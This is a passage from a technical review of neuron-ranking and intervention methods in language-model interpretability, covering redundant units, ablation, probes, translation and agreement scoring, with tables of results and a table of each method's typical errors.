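Units a and b closely resemble the group of six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that makes words beginning with a vowel more likely after "an". As the previous section described, removing any one of the six hardly changes the prediction. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* also tested each neuron by itself, with nearly all the other neurons in the six layers at zero. With all six at zero, the divergence from the original prediction averaged 4.56. Keeping only the strongest, a neuron in layer 14, reduced it to 0.68. This neuron can therefore produce most of the group's effect alone, but the other five can replace it when it is removed.

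*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) compares this problem to a puzzle from philosophy. Two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. A test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause, because the other rock still breaks the bottle. Mueller recommends testing in both directions, by ablating a unit when it is active and raising its activation when it is inactive. In the earlier example with the score min(A + B, 1), zeroing either unit alone changed nothing. But if both units start at 0, raising either one to 1 lifts the score from 0 to 1, so the experiment identifies both as causes.

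Mueller also noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated this kind of simultaneous redundancy in a large language model. The effects of several causes usually add up, so each has a measurable effect of its own. For example, zeroing unit a halves the lead of the entity score even though no tag changes, so it is useful to record scores as well as tags. The six neurons are more like the two rocks, because removing one barely changed even the probabilities.

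Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found units like d in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. The model answered ten two-option questions about capital cities. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 feed-forward neurons by the effect of zeroing them. Zeroing all 12 cut the correct option's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons' separate effects added up almost exactly to their joint effect, and zeroing them cut the lead by nearly as much (24%) on ten new questions.

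When Yavuz gave the 12 neurons the values they take on other capital questions, the lead did not change. Their activations are nearly constant: their typical size is 2.53, and they typically differ from their average on the other questions by only 0.12. The same neuron had the strongest effect on all ten questions, even after Yavuz swapped the order of the options. The answer depends on these neurons having roughly their usual values, but there is no evidence that they carry information about Paris or Stockholm. Neither a comparison with random neurons nor a test on new questions reveals this.

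Constant units do not distort every zeroing experiment. In Li and Subramani's six-task study of language models, replacing the selected feed-forward neurons with their means gave similar results to setting them to zero. The accuracy losses from the two ablations correlated at 0.80 or more. The necessity scores were 0.49 for both ablations with one attribution method, and 0.45 and 0.50 with the other. Since mean ablation takes little more computation than zeroing, it is worth running both.

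Two methods can also identify different units and both be right. In a second experiment, Yavuz used two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", to which the answer is Scar. Copying the activations of 12 selected neurons from the simpler question about the main character made three small models prefer "Simba" to "Scar". The same procedure changed the preferred answer for 28 of 32 combinations of model and question. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer.

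Such alternatives existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's original lead was small, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was large. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs a new test. It is consistent with the four-unit tagger, where the size of the lead determines whether one unit is enough to change the tag.

### Pairing each ranking with two probes

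Researchers usually judge a ranking by training a probe on its top k units, often the same kind of probe that produced the ranking. Antverg and Belinkov point out that this test mixes the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe. They also point out that it measures only what the activations encode, which is why unit c would get a perfect score.

To separate rankings from probes, they ran experiments in 156 settings of multilingual BERT. Each setting combines a language, an attribute such as gender or tense, and one of layers 2, 7 and 12. They compared three rankings:

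- The linear ranking orders units by their mean absolute weight in a linear probe. Antverg and Belinkov preferred this to the merging procedure of Dalvi and colleagues, which they found gives too many places to labels with few important units.
- The Gaussian ranking comes from the greedy search with the Gaussian probe.
- Probeless needs no probe.

They also reversed each ranking and added a random one, for seven rankings in total. They tested each ranking with both the linear and the Gaussian probe, using up to 150 units for each of the 14 combinations.

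All three methods passed a basic check. In most settings, a probe did better with the top units in a ranking than with random units, and better with random units than with the bottom units. The top-100 lists of the three methods always shared more units than the 1.7 expected by chance.

In slightly under half of the settings, every ranking beat random units with either probe. In the others, the choice of probe could affect accuracy more than the choice of units. Sometimes the Gaussian probe with random units, or with a reversed ranking, was more accurate than the linear probe with its own best units. In other settings the Gaussian probe failed after a few units, and the linear probe with a random or reversed ranking beat the Gaussian probe with its own best units. The accuracies therefore don't show that either probe finds better units, although testing each probe only with its own ranking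 would have suggested that the Gaussian probe does in the first case and the linear probe does in the second.

The Gaussian probe's high accuracy comes partly from memorising words. Beyond a certain number of units, its selectivity was lower than the linear probe's in every setting, whichever unit ranking it used. Memorising helps in part-of-speech tagging because many words belong to closed classes. The Gaussian probe won with poor units in most of the part-of-speech settings.

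Holding the probe fixed allows a fair comparison of the rankings. The Gaussian ranking was better for small groups of units and the linear ranking for larger ones. Probeless usually did worse than both, which would make it the worst of the three methods, but the test still measures only encoded information.

### Shifting units towards another value

Antverg and Belinkov then changed the units inside the model and recorded which word it predicted. The model's input was the complete sentence, so before any intervention it could reproduce the word. They used English, Spanish and French because they needed software that could analyse the predicted words.

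Zeroing units was uninformative. Hundreds of units in a layer could be zeroed without any effect. When errors appeared, the model mostly predicted common words such as "and" or "if", and with 600 to 700 units zeroed it often predicted meaningless punctuation. In some settings, zeroing units from the bottom of a ranking gave better results than zeroing those at the top.

Their alternative is translation, in the geometric sense of moving a point. It shifts a word's activations towards the average for a different label. For a word with label z, such as feminine, and a target label z′, such as masculine, the new activation of each selected unit n is

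h′_n = h_n + α_n × (q_n(z′) − q_n(z))

where q_n(z) is the unit's mean activation on words with label z. The coefficient α_n is largest for the top unit and falls to zero for the lowest-ranked one. Antverg and Belinkov tried maximum values from 1 to 12 on separate data and settled on 8.

In the four-unit tagger, translating a unit can change a tag when zeroing it does not. Zeroing a on an entity leaves the tag unchanged because b is enough to keep it. Translating a towards O with a coefficient of 2 moves it from 1 to 1 + 2 × (−1 − 1) = −3, so the difference between the scores becomes −2 and the tag changes to O. The same shift moves c from 2 to −6 without any effect, and d does not move because its mean is the same for both labels. Translation therefore identifies a and b even when applied to one unit at a time.

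Antverg and Belinkov count a change in the predicted word as a success only if the word keeps its dictionary form and changes its value for the attribute. If the attribute is tense, turning "makes" into "made" counts, but turning it into "make" or "prepared" does not. This condition tests whether an intervention is selective, meaning that it leaves unrelated information alone. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) draws on earlier work which holds that an intervention should be both selective and complete, meaning that it also removes all of the targeted property. Zeroing 50 units is far from complete, since the other 718 can still carry the attribute.

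For Spanish gender in layer 2, translating the top 50 Probeless units changed 49% of predictions, and 37% of all predictions changed in the intended way. Zeroing the same 50 units changed 1% of predictions, none in the intended way. The table covers the last layer for all eight combinations of language and attribute. Each cell gives the share of intended changes at the point where adding units stopped helping, and the number of units at that point.

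| Attribute | Linear ranking | Gaussian ranking | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English number | 11%, 130 units | 4%, 60 | 17%, 110 |
| English tense | 51%, 60 | 41%, 120 | 46%, 30 |
| Spanish number | 23%, 150 | 16%, 140 | 40%, 80 |
| Spanish tense | 31%, 130 | 18%, 70 | 33%, 60 |
| Spanish gender | 26%, 130 | 16%, 110 | 35%, 60 |
| French number | 7%, 110 | 11%, 150 | 33%, 120 |
| French tense | 14%, 150 | 7%, 110 | 15%, 90 |
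| French gender | 14%, 170 | 6%, 140 | 20%, 60 |

Across the three layers, Probeless had the highest share in 19 of the 24 settings, and the linear ranking had the highest in the other five. The order of the methods is thus nearly the reverse of what the probing accuracies suggested. In XLM-R, the other multilingual model, Probeless and the linear ranking performed about equally well, and the Gaussian ranking again did worse. Probeless also did best in most tests on models trained on a single language.

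This comparison somewhat favours Probeless, because Probeless ranks units by their difference in mean activation and the test shifts each unit by that same difference. Its top units therefore move further than those of the other rankings. Antverg and Belinkov themselves warn about tests that resemble the ranking method. The shifts are also very large. With a coefficient of 8, unit a would move from 1 to −15, a value it never takes. A fairer test would give every ranking the same total shift.

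### Why probe weights and mean differences diverge

A newer experiment comes close to that fairer test, although it uses directions in the hidden state instead of single units. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions that lie between a probe's weights and the plain difference in means:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the difference between the mean vectors of two classes, Σ is the covariance matrix within the classes, and I is the identity matrix. At λ = 0, the direction gives the best linear classifier if both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance. As λ grows, the direction approaches that of Δμ.

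If the units are uncorrelated, the probe's weight on each unit is proportional to the unit's mean difference divided by the sum of its variance and λ. Suppose unit 1 has a difference of 1 and a variance of 4, while unit 2 has a difference of 0.5 and a variance of 0.5. Probeless ranks unit 1 first. At λ = 0 the weights are 0.25 and 1, so the probe ranks unit 2 first. When λ exceeds 3, the probe also ranks unit 1 first. A unit that varies a lot for reasons unrelated to the label is a poor detector of the label, but the model may still respond strongly when the unit changes.

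Sadeghi and Becker tested directions for two properties, whether an answer is true and whether a review is positive, in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They measured how well each direction detects the property and how much adding it to the hidden state changes the model's behaviour. They scaled every direction to disturb predictions on unrelated text by the same amount, so that none could score better merely because it was added more strongly.

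The best detectors had λ close to the average variance of a unit. They scored a random example with the property above a random example without it 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for the difference in means. The directions that changed behaviour most were much closer to the difference in means, with λ between 10 and 316 times the average variance. This gap between the best λ for detection and the best λ for changing behaviour appeared in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property.

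For true answers, the best detector changed the model's preference 21% to 64% as much as the difference in means did. For positive reviews, the two were about equally effective. The results support Antverg and Belinkov's finding that mean differences are a better guide to what the model uses, and they come from a test that did not favour Probeless as theirs did. The results do not show which single units matter, because each direction changes all the units at once.

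### Scoring methods by agreement

Fan and colleagues made the same criticism of probing accuracy but proposed a different remedy. Their first experiment shows how weak the accuracy test is. For each of 20 part-of-speech tags, they selected units in every layer of BERT and trained a linear classifier to separate words with the tag from an equal number of other words, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. The table shows the averages.

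| Units selected by | 30 units | 50 | 70 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe with L2 penalty | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Linear probe with L1 penalty | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Probeless | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| IoU | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Random choice | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Thirty random units, 4% of a layer, already score 0.81, and with 100 units the best method beats random selection by only six points. The two sets of units selected by linear probe scored highest, which Fan and colleagues take as a sign that the test favours methods similar to itself.

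They therefore score a method by how far its choices agree with those of other methods. The first score, average overlap, is the mean IoU between a method's selected units and those of each other method. The second, NeuronVote, takes the order into account. Units get more points the nearer they are to the top of each method's list, and the summed points give a joint ranking. A method's score is its overlap with the top of that ranking.

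| Method | Average overlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| Elastic net probe (Dalvi and colleagues) | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| L1 probe | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| L2 probe | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| IoU | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Gaussian probe | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random choice | 0.021 | 0.021 |

These scores are averages over the top 10, 30 and 50 units for parts of speech in three layers of BERT. Probeless was also the most consistent method in two other models. The elastic net and L1 probes agreed less with the other methods in the last layer, where the elastic net's NeuronVote score in BERT fell to 0.391, from 0.544 in layer 6. Probeless fell only from 0.550 to 0.515.

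Fan and colleagues rely on agreement between methods because nobody has a list of the correct units for a tag, and because voting is a standard way to combine rankings when the right answer is unknown, as in web search. A list of correct units may not even exist, since different sets of units can carry the same property and one unit can serve several properties. They also argue that similar procedures cannot fully explain the agreement. Probeless and the elastic net work quite differently but shared up to 66% of their top units, while Probeless and IoU, which both use simple activation statistics, shared at most 30%.

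The main objection is that all six methods use only activations and labels, so none of them measures what the model does with a unit. In the four-unit tagger, Probeless and the penalised probes would all select c, so c would win the vote even though it has no effect on the tags. Agreement between these methods can support a claim that a unit encodes a property, but it cannot show that the model uses the unit.

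Some of the agreement also follows from the mathematics. With equal numbers of words in the two classes and all of a probe's weights at zero, the gradient of its average loss with respect to the weight of unit n is

−¼ × (mean activation of n on words with the tag − mean activation on the other words)

A very strong L1 penalty keeps all the weights at zero. If a researcher lowers the penalty gradually, the first unit to get a weight is the one with the steepest gradient, which is the unit with the largest absolute difference in means. The L1 probe therefore starts from the same unit as Probeless. Later units can differ because their gradients also depend on the units already in the probe. This may be why the probes with an L1 penalty agree with Probeless much more than the L2 probe does.

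A shared preference for units with large activations could have the same effect. Fan and colleagues also tried a variant of Probeless that divides each unit's mean difference by the range of its activations. In the four-unit tagger, this variant scores a, b and c equally, an improvement on Probeless. In BERT, its NeuronVote scores in the three layers were 0.464, 0.476 and 0.402, all lower than those of Probeless. Correcting a bias can lower a method's NeuronVote score if the other methods still have that bias.

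Noise may also contribute to the disagreement, since a method with noisy results cannot agree consistently with any other. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) compared directions estimated from two halves of the same data. In one model on English text, agreement between the halves was 0.858 for mean differences and 0.516 for probe weights. The gap was smaller in a larger model, at 0.877 against 0.676. The researchers did not select the layers for the probe's stability, which may put the probe at a disadvantage.

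Fan and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem when they write that a group of methods with nearly identical rankings could act as a "lobby" and lower the score of a new method that finds different units. To guard against this, they include many methods with different theoretical bases and publish the overlap between each pair, which would reveal a lobby. They also think a good method is unlikely in practice to find an entirely different set of units. Adding more methods helps only if some of them measure the model's output, as ablation and attribution do.

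Their ranking of the methods has some independent support. In Antverg and Belinkov's interventions on multilingual BERT, Probeless did best, the linear ranking second and the Gaussian ranking last, the same order as in the agreement scores. This makes it less likely that the agreement is only an artefact, though the interventions were themselves biased towards Probeless.

Researchers can also test a method on units whose role is already known, as Oikarinen and colleagues did when they compared scores for unit descriptions. Mueller similarly suggests building small models with redundant causes and checking which methods find those causes. For a tagger, a researcher could add a unit whose activation is always twice that of an existing unit and whose output weights are zero. A method meant to find the units the tagger uses should rank this copy last, but Probeless would rank it above the original.

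### Errors to expect from each method

The table lists the errors the methods are most prone to. A false positive is a unit that a method ranks highly but that does not do what the ranking suggests. A false negative is a relevant unit that a method misses.

| Method | Question it answers | Typical false positive | Typical false negative | Check that exposes the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating words | Which words raise this unit most? | A description that fits only the top words of one corpus | A unit that responds by going negative | Look at the full range of values, in several corpora and on near misses |
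| Difference in means (Probeless) | Whose average changes most with the label? | A unit with large activations that the model ignores | A unit with small activations, or one that is informative only with others | Standardise the activations, then compare with output weights or an intervention |
| Sensitivity | Which units directly raise this tag's score on its own words? | A unit that adds the same amount to every tag | A unit that acts through gates, other units or normalisation | Centre the output weights, and ablate the unit inside the network |
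| Gradient attribution | How much of this score passes through the unit? | A unit that pushes every prediction in the same direction | A unit whose effect has saturated | Change the baseline, and compare with another tag |
| Linear probe weights | Which units help a new classifier? | An unused unit, or one that only cancels noise | A near-copy of a unit that the probe already uses | Compare with random units, and intervene in the model |
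| Greedy search with a Gaussian probe | Which small group predicts the label best? | A group that lets the probe recognise words | A unit with an unusual distribution, or a pair that is useful only together | Give the group to a different probe, and measure selectivity |
| Zeroing one unit | Does the output change if this unit is zero? | A nearly constant unit that the model needs at its usual value | One of several interchangeable units | Use the mean instead of zero, and ablate units in groups |
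| Mean ablation | Does the output depend on how this unit varies? | A unit that every tag needs | One of several interchangeable units | Measure the damage to other tags, and ablate units in groups |
| Translation | Can these units switch the property? | A unit that has an effect only at values it never normally takes | A unit outside the selected group, or one that moved too little | Count intended and unintended changes separately, with equal shifts for every ranking |
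| Agreement between methods | Which units do several methods select? | A unit that all the methods favour because of a shared bias | A unit that only one method can detect | Add a unit with a known role, and include methods that measure the output |
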